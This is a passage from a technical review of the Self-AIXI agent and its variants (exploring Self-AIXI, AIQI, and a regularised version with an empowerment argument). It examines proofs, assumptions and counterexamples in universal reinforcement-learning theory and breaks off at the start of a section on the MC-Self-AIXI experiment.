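$$0 \;\leq\; \max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a) - V^\zeta_\xi(h) \;\leq\; V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h) - V^\zeta_\xi(h) \;\leq\; D_\infty(\xi^{\pi_S},\xi^\zeta \mid h)$$

The last step bounds the difference in value by the total variation distance.

By the first assumption, the class contains $\pi_S$ with prior weight $\omega(\pi_S) > 0$, so $\xi^\zeta(h) \geq \omega(\pi_S)\,\xi^{\pi_S}(h)$ for every history $h$. Because of this dominance, the merging-of-opinions theorem applies, and the distance $D_\infty$ tends to 0 with $\xi^{\pi_S}$-probability 1. Since the distance never exceeds 1, its expectation also tends to 0. For any $\beta > 0$, there is a time $t_0$ after which the expected one-step gap stays below $\beta$.

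This expectation averages over histories in which $\pi_S$ chooses the actions, so it doesn't measure the one-step gap after an action that $\pi_S$ would reject.

### From one step to the whole future

A small one-step gap means that the agent has little to gain from one good choice followed by its usual behaviour, as its self-model describes it. It may still have much to gain from several good choices in a row. Lemma 15 connects the two. Write the total gap as

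$$\Delta(h) = V^*_\xi(h) - V^\zeta_\xi(h).$$

Catt and colleagues state the lemma for a single policy, which both produces the histories and supplies the values. In Theorem 16 they apply it to histories from $\pi_S$ and values of $\zeta$. The proof still works if its conditions refer to this same pair, as they do here.

The total gap splits into two parts:

$$\Delta(h) = \Big(\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a) - V^\zeta_\xi(h)\Big) + \Big(\max_a Q^*_\xi(h,a) - \max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)\Big)$$

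The first part is the one-step gap, whose expectation is below $\beta$. In the second part, both values include the same immediate reward for the same action. That reward cancels, leaving only the discounted gap one step later:

$$\max_a Q^*_\xi(h,a) - \max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a) \;\leq\; \gamma\,\max_a\sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)$$

The maximum on the right picks the action after which the gap is largest, and the agent may never take that action. The proof therefore needs to relate the gap after the worst action to the gap after the agent's own. The sensible off-policy condition supplies this relation. It requires that, from some time onward,

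$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big] \;\leq\; (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big]$$

for some $\alpha$ with $1+\alpha < 1/\gamma$. Both expectations run over the agent's own histories, and on the right the agent also chooses the next action.

The rest is short. Let $\delta$ be the largest expected total gap at any time from $t_0$ onward. The two parts together give $\delta \leq \beta + \gamma(1+\alpha)\delta$, and solving for $\delta$ gives the bound in the lemma:

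$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(h)] < \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total gap is below $10\beta$ when $\alpha = 0$, below about $18\beta$ when $\alpha = 0.05$, and below $100\beta$ when $\alpha = 0.1$. Once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.111, the lemma gives no bound. The limit on $\alpha$ is stricter for a more patient agent. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.0101, and even with $\alpha = 0$ the bound is $100\beta$.

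For a fixed $\alpha$ within the limit, the multiplier stays the same while $\beta$ can be as small as one likes, so the expected total gap tends to 0. Self-AIXI's value lies between $V^\zeta_\xi$ and $V^*_\xi$, so its own shortfall tends to 0 as well. That is Theorem 16:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\xi\big[V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\big] \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

### From the agent's beliefs to the true environment

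Theorem 16 averages over percepts drawn from the mixture environment, but the agent receives its percepts from the true environment $\mu$. Theorem 18, which Catt and colleagues call their main theorem, closes this difference with dominance. Since $\xi^{\pi_S}(h) \geq w(\mu)\,\mu^{\pi_S}(h)$ and the shortfall is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\mu\big[V^*_\xi - V^{\pi_S}_\xi\big] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{w(\mu)}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\xi\big[V^*_\xi - V^{\pi_S}_\xi\big].$$

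If $\mu$ has prior weight 1/1,024 and the expected shortfall under $\xi$ is 0.00001, the expected shortfall under $\mu$ is at most about 0.01. The factor $1/w(\mu)$ is constant, so the limit is still zero. The theorem doesn't give a time by which the shortfall becomes small, and the guarantee takes longer to become useful in environments with low prior weight.

Theorem 18 changes where the histories come from, but it still measures values by the agent's beliefs. For a fixed history, $V^\pi_\xi$ is the policy's average value over all environments in the class, weighted by their current plausibility. Catt and colleagues can therefore restate the theorem as the claim that Self-AIXI's score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure approaches the maximum, when the measure uses these updated weights instead of the prior ones.

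To compare the rewards that the two agents would really receive, Theorem 21 needs a further assumption. The difference between AIXI's and Self-AIXI's true values is at most the sum of three differences:

- AIXI's value in $\mu$ against its value in $\xi$
- AIXI's value in $\xi$ against Self-AIXI's value in $\xi$
- Self-AIXI's value in $\xi$ against its value in $\mu$

The second vanishes by Theorem 18, and the third by the merging of opinions. Catt and colleagues handle the first by assuming that, on Self-AIXI's histories, the mixture environment learns to predict what would happen if AIXI took over.

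Self-AIXI's experience may not supply this knowledge. Suppose that in every round the agent can stay, for a reward of 0.5, or leave for good. It believes that leaving is equally likely to bring a reward of 1 or a reward of 0 in every round from then on, so it values both options at 0.5. Self-AIXI may break the tie by always staying, and AIXI by leaving. If leaving actually brings 1, AIXI's true value is 1 and Self-AIXI's is 0.5 in every round. Theorem 18 still holds, with a shortfall of exactly zero, but the assumption of Theorem 21 fails because Self-AIXI never leaves and so doesn't find out what leaving brings.

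### What the off-policy condition requires

The sensible off-policy condition is hard to satisfy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected total gap after the worst available action may exceed the gap after the agent's own action by at most about 11%. The theorem concludes that the gap after the agent's own action shrinks to zero, so the gap after the worst action must shrink at nearly the same rate. The agent's self-model must therefore predict near-optimal behaviour even after actions the agent never takes, which the merging of opinions can't guarantee.

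Catt and colleagues call the condition plausible and conjecture that it holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that it "essentially assumes the conclusion". *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* calls the condition slightly unnatural and adds that no one has shown it to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

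Wyeth illustrates the problem with an example similar to the two doors, suggested by a pseudonymous contributor, Diffractor. An agent that can swim well wants to reach another island, but it may never jump in because it isn't sure it would choose to swim rather than sink. The off-policy condition excludes such cases by requiring, in effect, that the agent already know what it would do in the water.

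An inequality from Kim and Lee shows more exactly which off-policy histories matter. After any history, the total gap is at most the one-step gap plus $\gamma$ times the expected total gap after a particular action $a'$. This is the action with the largest difference between its value under optimal behaviour and its value under the policy in question. Applying the inequality $L$ times bounds the total gap by the discounted one-step gaps along the path of these actions, plus $\gamma^L$. For a near-optimal result, the one-step gap needs to be small along this path. Self-AIXI may never follow the path, in which case its experience doesn't make the gap there small.

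### An agent that never tries the better action

The island example doesn't specify whether the agent's policy class contains its true policy. The following example, constructed for illustration and not a published result, assumes that it does and still fails.

The agent plays two-move episodes forever and chooses $a$ or $b$ at each move. At the second move it receives 0.6 if it played $a$ twice, 1 if it played $b$ twice, and 0 if it played one of each. It knows these rules, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Its policy class contains two policies, with weight 1/2 each:

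- The repeating policy starts every episode with $a$ and then repeats whatever the first move was. It therefore plays $b$ only after a first move of $b$.
- The erring policy plays $a$ with probability 0.9 at every move and errs by playing $b$ with probability 0.1.

When the agent considers starting with $b$, it updates its self-model on that action. The repeating policy never starts with $b$, so all the weight goes to the erring policy. That policy would take $a$ next nine times in ten, so the agent expects 0.1 from the episode. If it starts with $a$, it expects at least 0.54. Later episodes don't favour $b$ either, because the erring policy earns 0.496 per episode on average and the repeating policy 0.6. The agent therefore starts with $a$.

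After $a$, repeating it earns 0.6 and switching earns 0, so the agent plays $a$ again. If an episode started with $b$, repeating it would earn 1 and switching would earn 0, so the agent would play $b$ again. The repeating policy makes exactly these choices, so the class contains the agent's true policy. The same reasoning holds for any positive starting weights.

The self-model then learns as the theory predicts. Each move of $a$ multiplies the odds in favour of the repeating policy by $1/0.9$, so after 50 moves that policy's weight is about 0.995. The agent predicts its own actions almost perfectly, and the one-step gap tends to zero, but the agent still earns 0.6 in every episode, while AIXI would earn 1.

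The off-policy condition fails here. The values after the first move of a late episode, when the self-model is nearly certain of the repeating policy, are approximately as follows:

| First move | Optimal value | Value of the mixture policy | Gap | Value of the agent's own policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.486 | 0.316 | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.171 |
| $b$ | 0.526 | 0.221 | 0.305 | 0.356 | 0.171 |

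For the mixture policy, the gap after $b$ is about 1.79 times the gap after $a$, above the limit of 1.11. The path in Kim and Lee's inequality begins with $b$, and after that move the one-step gap is 0.09 however long the agent has been learning.

The last two columns show why Theorem 16 needs the condition to be stated in terms of the mixture policy's values. Catt and colleagues define "sensible off-policy" as a property of a policy, measured by that policy's own values. By the agent's own values, both first moves lead to the same gap. Both second moves do too, because a new episode follows either way. On this reading the condition holds with $\alpha = 0$, yet the agent doesn't approach AIXI, so Theorem 16 would be false. Lemma 15 still holds because its other condition fails: by the agent's own values, a single move of $b$ at the start of an episode would gain 0.036, and this gain never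 shrinks.

The example also depends on the correction to equation 3. With the uncorrected weights, the agent wouldn't treat $b$ as evidence for the erring policy. It would expect 1 from the episode if it were running the repeating policy and 0.1 if it were running the erring one. Once the repeating policy had more than about 52% of the weight, the agent would start with $b$. The repeating policy would then no longer describe the agent, and the class would no longer contain the agent's true policy.

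The condition is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary, since it can also fail when the agent behaves optimally. If two moves of $a$ brought 1 and two moves of $b$ brought 0.6, the agent would make the same choices, and these would now be optimal. The gap after $a$ would shrink to zero as the self-model improved, but the gap after $b$ would not, because the agent would still expect to err after that move. The ratio of the second gap to the first would therefore grow without limit.

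### Why containing the agent's policy is not enough

The erring-policy example follows from a more general construction, which is also an illustration and not a published theorem. Catt and colleagues note that a designer can add the mixture environment $\xi$ to its own class without changing the mixture, because mixing $\xi$ with itself gives $\xi$. They suggest applying the same logic to policies, but adding $\pi_S$ to the policy class changes the mixture policy, which might change the agent's choices. Meulemans and colleagues make the related observation that if one of their embedded agents plans with Bayesian beliefs, its true policy depends on its own prior weights.

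For Self-AIXI, however, the added policy does not change any choice. Suppose that the original mixture policy gives every action positive probability and that the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule. After a history in which some past action differs from what $\pi_S$ would have done, the added policy has weight zero, so the action values are unchanged. After any other history, conditioning on an action that $\pi_S$ rejects reduces the added policy's weight to zero, so that action's value is also unchanged. For the action that $\pi_S$ chooses, the new value is an average of the old one and the value of continuing with $\pi_S$. By policy improvement, that average is at least as large as the old value, so the action that was best stays best.

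A designer can satisfy the first assumption without changing the agent's behaviour, starting from any such policy class, however badly it predicts the agent. Starting from the erring policy alone, Self-AIXI behaves like the repeating policy, and adding that policy produces the example above. The assumption makes the agent's forecasts come true on the histories it produces, but doesn't by itself make those histories good. A class built around one agent is much narrower than a natural class such as all computable policies. Reflective oracles, idealised devices that let programs reason about each other's output, yield a broad class that contains the agent's policy.

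Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy condition with a more transparent one he calls self-trust, which requires the agent to assign a probability of at least $1-\delta$ to the combination of the true environment and its own policy. His theorem stated that, in a deterministic environment, a small enough $\delta$ would make the agent arbitrarily close to optimal. He has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent can underestimate the values of actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

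The erring-policy example shows the difficulty. Even if the agent gives the repeating policy a starting weight of 0.999, considering $b$ as a first move reduces that weight to zero, and $b$ still looks bad. This changes only if the agent is certain that it follows the repeating policy and uses that policy's rule to predict its actions even after a first move of $b$. It would then expect to follow $b$ with another $b$, so it would start with $b$, contrary to its self-model. An agent whose beliefs about itself are exactly correct after every history is optimal, but one that is only close to certain may not be nearly optimal.

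Random exploration removes this particular trap, because if the agent's true policy sometimes starts with $b$ by chance, the agent can consider $b$ without ruling that policy out. Kim and Lee agree with Wyeth that the original assumptions are unjustified, and they use exploration to prove a near-optimality result without the off-policy condition.

### The self-optimising result

Theorems 16, 18 and 21 compare Self-AIXI with AIXI, which may do badly in the true environment. Theorem 22 concerns the best achievable value in that environment, $V^*_\mu$. Hutter proved a result of this kind for AIXI in 2002. If some sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ approaches the optimal value in every environment of the class, then AIXI does too. Researchers call this property self-optimising.

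For Self-AIXI, Catt and colleagues add an assumption about the self-model. The policies $\pi_t$ must belong to the policy class, and after every history the mixture policy must be almost as good as they are:

$$V^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t}) \geq V^{\pi_t}_\xi(h_{<t}) - \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \to 0$$

The proof compares Self-AIXI with an imaginary agent that knows which environment it is in. That agent's expected value under Self-AIXI's current beliefs is $\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$. The expected value of the policies $\pi_t$ approaches this quantity because they approach the optimum in every environment. The added assumption ensures that the mixture policy's expected value does too, and Self-AIXI does at least as well as the mixture policy. Self-AIXI's average shortfall over all the environments therefore tends to zero. The shortfall is never negative in any environment, and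 the weight of the true environment $\mu$ doesn't tend to zero, so the shortfall in $\mu$ also tends to zero.

The proof relies mainly on the added assumption that the mixture policy becomes optimal. Given this assumption, it only has to show that Self-AIXI does no worse than the mixture policy, which is its self-model. The assumption fails in the erring-policy example, where the optimal policy earns 1 per episode and the mixture policy earns at most 0.6.

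Catt and colleagues have not yet found interesting classes of environments and policies that satisfy all the assumptions together. Suitable environment classes are known for AIXI's version of the theorem. One is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state it has left. But Catt and colleagues say there may not yet be any widely recognised class in which self-optimising policies exist under the geometric discounting that Lemma 15 uses.

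## Variants that add exploration, predict action values or regularise the policy

Kim and Lee replace the sensible off-policy condition with occasional random actions, so that Self-AIXI learns how it behaves after moves it would otherwise avoid. They also propose another agent, AIQI, which predicts its own future reward directly instead of modelling the world and itself. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's choice rule and argue from it that ideal agents have an intrinsic drive towards power.

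### Self-AIXI with random exploration

At each step, the exploring agent makes Self-AIXI's usual choice with probability $1-\tau$ and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random:

$$\pi_S(a \mid h_{<t}) = (1-\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[a=a^*] + \frac{\tau}{|\mathcal{A}|}, \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a}\,Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]$ equals 1 for the preferred action and 0 for the others. With two actions and $\tau = 0.1$, the agent takes its preferred action with probability 0.95. This is called ε-greedy exploration, although here $\tau$ is the exploration rate and ε measures how far the agent may remain from optimal. Kim and Lee define the action value as the expected return given the history and the action, so they use the corrected value rather than equation 3.

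Random actions correct the forecast that kept the agent from choosing $b$ in the erring-policy example, where playing $a$ twice earns 0.6 and playing $b$ twice earns 1. With $\tau = 0.1$, the agent starts about 50 of every 1,000 episodes with $b$ by chance. It then sees that repeating $b$ earns 1 and switching earns 0, so it repeats $b$ about 95% of the time. A self-model that includes the agent's true policy must learn to predict this repetition. The forecast for starting with $b$ then approaches 0.95, compared with 0.57 for starting with $a$, so the agent changes its first move to $b$.

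The proof makes this argument general. By the merging of opinions, the total variation distance between the agent's forecasts and the true future eventually stays below any chosen $\beta > 0$. Those forecasts might still be wrong after actions the agent rarely takes. But the agent takes any particular sequence of $k$ actions with probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^k$, so a large error after that sequence would add noticeably to the total distance. Lemma 5.5 turns this into a bound. With probability 1 there is a time after which, for every later $t$ and every $m \geq t$,

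$$\sum_{h'_{<m},\,a'_m}\nu(e'_{t:m-1} \mid h_{<t}\,\|\,a'_{t:m-1})\,\Big|Q^\zeta_\xi(h'_{<m},a'_m) - Q^{\pi_S}_\nu(h'_{<m},a'_m)\Big| \;<\; 2\beta\Big(\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\tau}\Big)^{m-t+1}$$

The left side is the expected error in the agent's action values at step $m$, summed over the available actions, if some fixed deterministic policy chose the actions from $t$ to $m-1$. With two actions, $\tau = 0.1$ and a path of three actions, the factor on the right is $20^3 = 8{,}000$. Keeping the error below 0.01 then requires $\beta$ to be below about 0.0000006. The error eventually falls below 0.01 because $\beta$ can be arbitrarily small.

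Accurate action values make the one-step gap small along every such path, apart from the loss caused by random actions, which the proof bounds by $2\tau$ per step. This includes the path in Kim and Lee's inequality for the total gap, which Self-AIXI without exploration might never follow. Kim and Lee say that the rest of their proof for AIQI carries over almost unchanged, and that the final ε depends on the exploration rate. Carrying out those steps gives

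$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\big(V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_S}_\nu(h_{<t})\big) \;\leq\; \frac{2\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

with $\nu^{\pi_S}$-probability 1. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.001$, the agent ends up within 0.02 of the best achievable value. At $\tau = 0.05$ the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

Wyeth had made a similar observation in 2025 about a related agent whose hardware sometimes corrupts its actions. He noted that the agent's value forecasts converge even for actions it would not choose, provided the corruption always has some fixed chance of producing any action.

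### What the new proof still assumes

Kim and Lee's result removes the off-policy condition but still requires the agent's own policy to belong to the policy class, although they describe the result as free of ad hoc assumptions. Lemma 5.5 doesn't state this requirement, but its proof applies the merging of opinions to $\pi_S$ through Lemma 5.2, which covers only policies in the policy class and environments in the environment class.

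| | Catt and colleagues | Kim and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| True environment in the environment class | Required | Required |
| Agent's own policy in the policy class | Required | Required |
| Sensible off-policy condition | Required | Not required |
| Permanent random exploration | Not required | Required |
| What the value approaches | AIXI's value, by the agent's own beliefs | The best achievable value in the true environment, to within ε |
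| Type of convergence | In expectation | With probability 1 |

The guarantee is stronger than Theorem 18 because it concerns the true environment. This is possible because random actions also test the agent's beliefs about the world. AIXI, which is deterministic, lacks this property. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that, when the class of environments is broad enough, no deterministic policy can get closer than 1/4 to the optimum in this sense.

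Exploration also makes the assumption about the policy class harder to satisfy. A designer can add a deterministic Self-AIXI's policy to the class without changing the agent's behaviour, but adding an exploring agent's policy can change what it does. Suppose the class at first contains only the erring policy. The agent then prefers to start with $a$, and its true policy is to start with $a$ 95% of the time and repeat the first move 95% of the time. If the designer adds this policy, the agent gradually becomes confident that it would repeat $b$, so it begins to prefer $b$ as its first move and the added policy no longer describes it. The designer needs a class that contains the policy the agent follows when it uses that class, and Kim and Lee don't construct one for Self-AIXI.

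### What exploration costs

The exploration rate is constant, so the agent never stops losing some reward. In the two-move example with $\tau = 0.1$, it eventually earns about 0.93 per episode, compared with 0.6 without exploration and 1 for AIXI.

An accurate self-model also predicts the agent's future random actions, and this changes what the agent should do. Suppose Wyeth's swimmer needs 20 strokes to reach the other island and drowns if it chooses to sink at any of them. With $\tau = 0.1$ it has a 5% chance of sinking at each stroke, so it arrives only about 36% of the time. Staying ashore may then be right for this agent, though AIXI would swim across.

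The guarantee doesn't protect the agent from irreversible mistakes either. The theorem compares the agent's value with the best value still available after its history so far. Suppose one of two actions permanently ends all reward and the other always pays 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.001$, an agent that hasn't yet taken the fatal action is only about 0.005 below the optimum. But it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of taking that action at each step, so fewer than 1% of such agents survive 10,000 steps. After the fatal action, the best achievable value is zero, so the gap is also zero and the theorem holds throughout. Partly for this reason, Catt and colleagues decided not to require convergence to the true optimum. They cite earlier work in which agents that meet that requirement die with certainty.

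### AIQI: predicting the return itself

Self-AIXI predicts percepts and actions and calculates action values from these predictions. AIQI, short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", learns to predict the discounted reward directly. Kim and Lee present it as the first model-free agent proved to be near-optimal in general environments. A model-free agent doesn't learn a model of how the world responds to its actions.

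After a history and a possible action, AIQI predicts the return over the next $H$ steps:

$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

It rounds this number down to a multiple of $1/M$, so that with $M = 10$ a return of 0.57 counts as 0.5. Its hypotheses are return-predictors, each of which gives a probability for every possible rounded return. AIQI averages them into a mixture $\psi$ and updates their weights by Bayes' rule when it learns the actual returns. The estimated value of an action is the mean of the predicted distribution,

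$$\hat{Q}(h_{<t},a) = \sum_{z} z\,\psi(z \mid h_{<t}a),$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from random exploration at rate $\tau$.

Delayed returns complicate learning. At step 10, an agent with $H = 3$ doesn't yet know its return from step 9, because that includes the rewards of steps 10 and 11. AIQI therefore uses several predictors in rotation. With three of them, the predictor for step 10 receives the history with the returns from steps 1, 4 and 7 inserted. The return from step 7 covers the rewards of steps 7 to 9, which the agent already has. At step 11 the agent switches to another predictor, which receives the returns from steps 2, 5 and 8. In general there are $N$ predictors, where $N$ is at least $H$.

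AIQI still predicts itself, because its return depends on its later actions. In the example of the two doors, the return from going on depends on which door the agent then opens, so a correct prediction must account for that choice, even though AIQI never explicitly assigns a probability to it. Kim and Lee describe the agent as evaluating its past behaviour as if a single policy had produced it, and then improving on that policy with its next action.

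AIQI has the same kind of circularity as Self-AIXI. Its class of return-predictors must contain the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy, and that policy depends on the mixture over the class. Kim and Lee call this requirement the grain-of-truth condition and use reflective oracles to satisfy it.

Under this condition, they prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ a designer can choose the settings so that, in every environment of the class, AIQI's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value with probability 1. The proof uses the same steps as the one for exploring Self-AIXI, with extra error terms for the rounding and the limited horizon. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem allows an exploration rate of at most 0.001 and requires at least 1,000 rounding levels, a horizon of 66 steps and 104 predictors. The theorem gives no useful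 estimate of how long learning takes. With two actions and these settings, the argument applies only once the total variation distance between predicted and actual futures is below about $10^{-129}$.

The result extends to several interacting AIQI agents, if each has a grain of truth about the environment that the others create for it. The agents then approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

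The guarantee depends on AIQI learning from its own behaviour. Kim and Lee prove that it can fail if another policy generated the history. In their construction, an episode gives a reward of 1 if every action is "1", 0 if the agent starts with "1" and then deviates, and a guaranteed smaller reward, say 0.3, if it starts with anything else. The other policy rarely completes the sequence, so its average reward after starting with "1" is only 0.15. AIQI learns these averages and avoids "1", although it could complete the sequence itself. AIXI would use its knowledge of the rules to plan the whole sequence. Self-AIXI would make the same mistake as AIQI if its self-model had learned from the other policy's actions.

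AIQI also lacks the safety advantage that Catt and colleagues see in a separate self-model. If AIQI predicts a return of 0.4 for going on to the doors, an inspector can't tell whether it expects to open the wrong door or expects the right door to give a low reward.

Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI that uses context tree weighting to predict returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that predicts percepts with the same algorithm and plans by sampling possible futures. The tests were a biased form of rock-paper-scissors, a simplified poker game and a 4×4 grid, with eight runs each. AIQI earned more reward in the same computing time on all three because it didn't have to plan. However, the computing budget was tight. Kim and Lee reduced the planner's simulations on the grid and ended its runs after 10,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for AIQI. They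 note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. They also set $N = H$, which the theorem doesn't allow.

### A regularised Self-AIXI

Hayashi and Takahashi start by turning action values into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$q(a \mid h_{<t}) = \frac{\exp Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t},a')}$$

The action with the highest value also has the highest probability, so choosing the most probable action gives Self-AIXI's choice. They treat AIXI the same way, with $Q^*_\xi$ in place of $Q^\zeta_\xi$. Their version of Self-AIXI then chooses

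$$\arg\max_a\Big\{Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a) + \lambda\big(\ln\zeta(a \mid h) - \ln\pi^*(a \mid h)\big)\Big\},$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term, the difference between the two logarithms. They call the term an established part of Self-AIXI, but the definition by Catt and colleagues doesn't contain it. Setting $\lambda = 0$ recovers the original agent.

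Hayashi and Takahashi intend the term to draw the mixture policy towards the optimal one, but with $\lambda > 0$, as in their definition, it pushes the agent's choices away from it. The term penalises actions that are more probable under the optimal policy than under the self-model, and rewards those that are less probable. In the two-door example, the left door is worth 1 and the right 0, and the self-model gives the left door probability 0.4. Using the softmax of these values as $\pi^*$ gives the left door a probability of about 0.73. With $\lambda = 1$, the left door then scores about 0.40 and the right door about 0.80, so the agent opens the right door. If $\pi^*$ is deterministic, every action to which it assigns probability zero receives an infinite bonus.

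Their appendix later gives $\lambda$ as negative. This reverses the effect, and with a deterministic $\pi^*$ the agent simply copies the optimal policy from the start. But an agent that could calculate $\pi^*$ would have no need to learn it. The appendix also says that the term is often the same for every action and then drops out. That is true of the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid h)\big(\ln\pi^*(a \mid h) - \ln\zeta(a \mid h)\big),$$

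which averages the difference between the logarithms over all actions and measures how far the self-model is from the optimal policy. It isn't true of the choice rule, which uses the difference for one action at a time.

### Does the agent maximise empowerment?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. It is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions $z$ and the future. An agent with four possible actions has 2 bits of empowerment if they lead to four distinguishable outcomes, and none if they all lead to the same outcome.

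The exact quantity is hard to compute, so researchers use an approximation $q$ of the probability that the agent took particular actions, given the outcome. This variational estimate equals the mutual information minus the error of the approximation. Hayashi and Takahashi identify the true probability of the actions with the optimal policy and the approximation with the mixture policy. The error then becomes the divergence between the two policies, and variational empowerment becomes

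$$\mathcal{E} = \max_q\Big(-\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Big) + \mathcal{I},$$

where $k$ is the number of actions in the sequence and $\mathcal{I}$ is the mutual information. They conclude that as Self-AIXI learns to predict optimal behaviour, it maximises empowerment.

The identification doesn't follow from the softmax form, which shows only that two rules select the same best action. In the door example, the self-model gives the left door a probability of 0.4, the softmax gives it 0.73, and Self-AIXI opens it with certainty. In addition, a policy gives the probability of an action before its outcome, while empowerment also needs the probability once the outcome is known. For a single action, using the policy for both probabilities makes them equal, so the mutual information is zero however much control the agent has.

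Even if one accepts the formula, reducing the divergence makes the estimate of empowerment more accurate without giving the agent more control. An agent locked in a cell where every action has the same effect may predict its own actions perfectly and still have no empowerment. AIXI would enter such a cell if it correctly predicted a reward of 1 at every step inside and 0 everywhere else.

The convergence claims also rest on borrowed or added assumptions. Hayashi and Takahashi take from Catt and colleagues the result that Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's, but they mention only the condition that the classes be expressive enough and omit the off-policy condition. That theorem concerns the original agent, without the new term. They argue that the optimal policy is a fixed point for the modified agent, so an agent that already predicts optimal behaviour would continue to do so, but this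 doesn't show that the agent will reach that policy.

They also claim that the divergence between $\pi^*$ and $\zeta$ tends to zero, but this doesn't follow from equal values. If two actions are equally good, AIXI may always take one and Self-AIXI the other. Both agents earn the same reward, but the divergence grows without limit as Self-AIXI becomes certain of its own choice.

The argument about power-seeking also requires the agent's objective to include the mutual information $\mathcal{I}$. Hayashi and Takahashi imagine an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which offers more control. They argue that an agent that seeks empowerment prefers that region even without an advantage in reward. However, their choice rule for Self-AIXI includes only the action value and the comparison of policies. Control may still help an agent earn more reward later, but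 that is the familiar instrumental argument for power-seeking, which they set out to go beyond.

Adding empowerment to the objective would produce the drive for control that Hayashi and Takahashi describe, but the agent would no longer converge to AIXI. With a fixed bonus of 0.1 per bit, for example, it would choose a reward of 0.7 with 2 bits of control over a reward of 0.8 with none. Hayashi and Takahashi suggest reducing the weight of such a term over time so that reward eventually dominates. The agent could then approach AIXI's performance, but its intrinsic preference for control would fade too.

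## The MC-Self-AIXI experiment

Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction in one small experiment, which they call a heuristic evaluation. They gave MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, a learned model of its own actions to use while planning. The new version, MC-Self-AIXI, earned clearly more reward than MC-AIXI in three of five tasks and about the same in the other two. Both versions search through many possible sequences of moves, so the experiment tests whether a self-model helps a planner. It doesn't test Self-AIXI's one-step choice, in which the self-model replaces the search.

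### How MC-AIXI predicts and plans

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) replaces the two uncomputable parts of AIXI with practical algorithms. It uses context tree weighting instead of AIXI's mixture environment to predict percepts, and Monte Carlo tree search instead of exhaustive planning to choose actions.

Context tree weighting predicts one bit at a time, so the agent first writes its history in binary. The simplest model ignores the past and only counts: after $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives the next bit a probability of $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$ of being a one. Other models keep separate counts for different contexts, a context being the last few bits of the history. The algorithm averages over all such models up to a maximum context length $D$, with more weight on simpler ones. For each context, it computes a probability for all the bits that have followed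 it so far:

$$P_w = \tfrac12 P_{\text{count}} + \tfrac12 P_w^0\,P_w^1$$

The first term uses a single set of counts for the context. The second splits the context in two according to one earlier bit and multiplies the results. Processing each new bit takes work proportional to $D$, whereas going through the models one by one would take about $2^{2^D}$ steps.

Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of each action by simulating possible futures. The agent builds a tree of histories that could follow the present one. In each simulation it moves down the tree, drawing percepts from its environment model and choosing at each point the action with the highest score:

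$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average return from earlier simulations that took action $a$ after history $h$, $T$ counts visits, $m$ is the number of moves left, $\beta-\alpha$ is the range of possible rewards, and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours actions with high average returns, and the second favours actions the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new history, the agent adds it to the tree and chooses the remaining moves by a simple rule called a rollout policy. It then updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, it takes the action with the highest average.

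### The change and the five tasks

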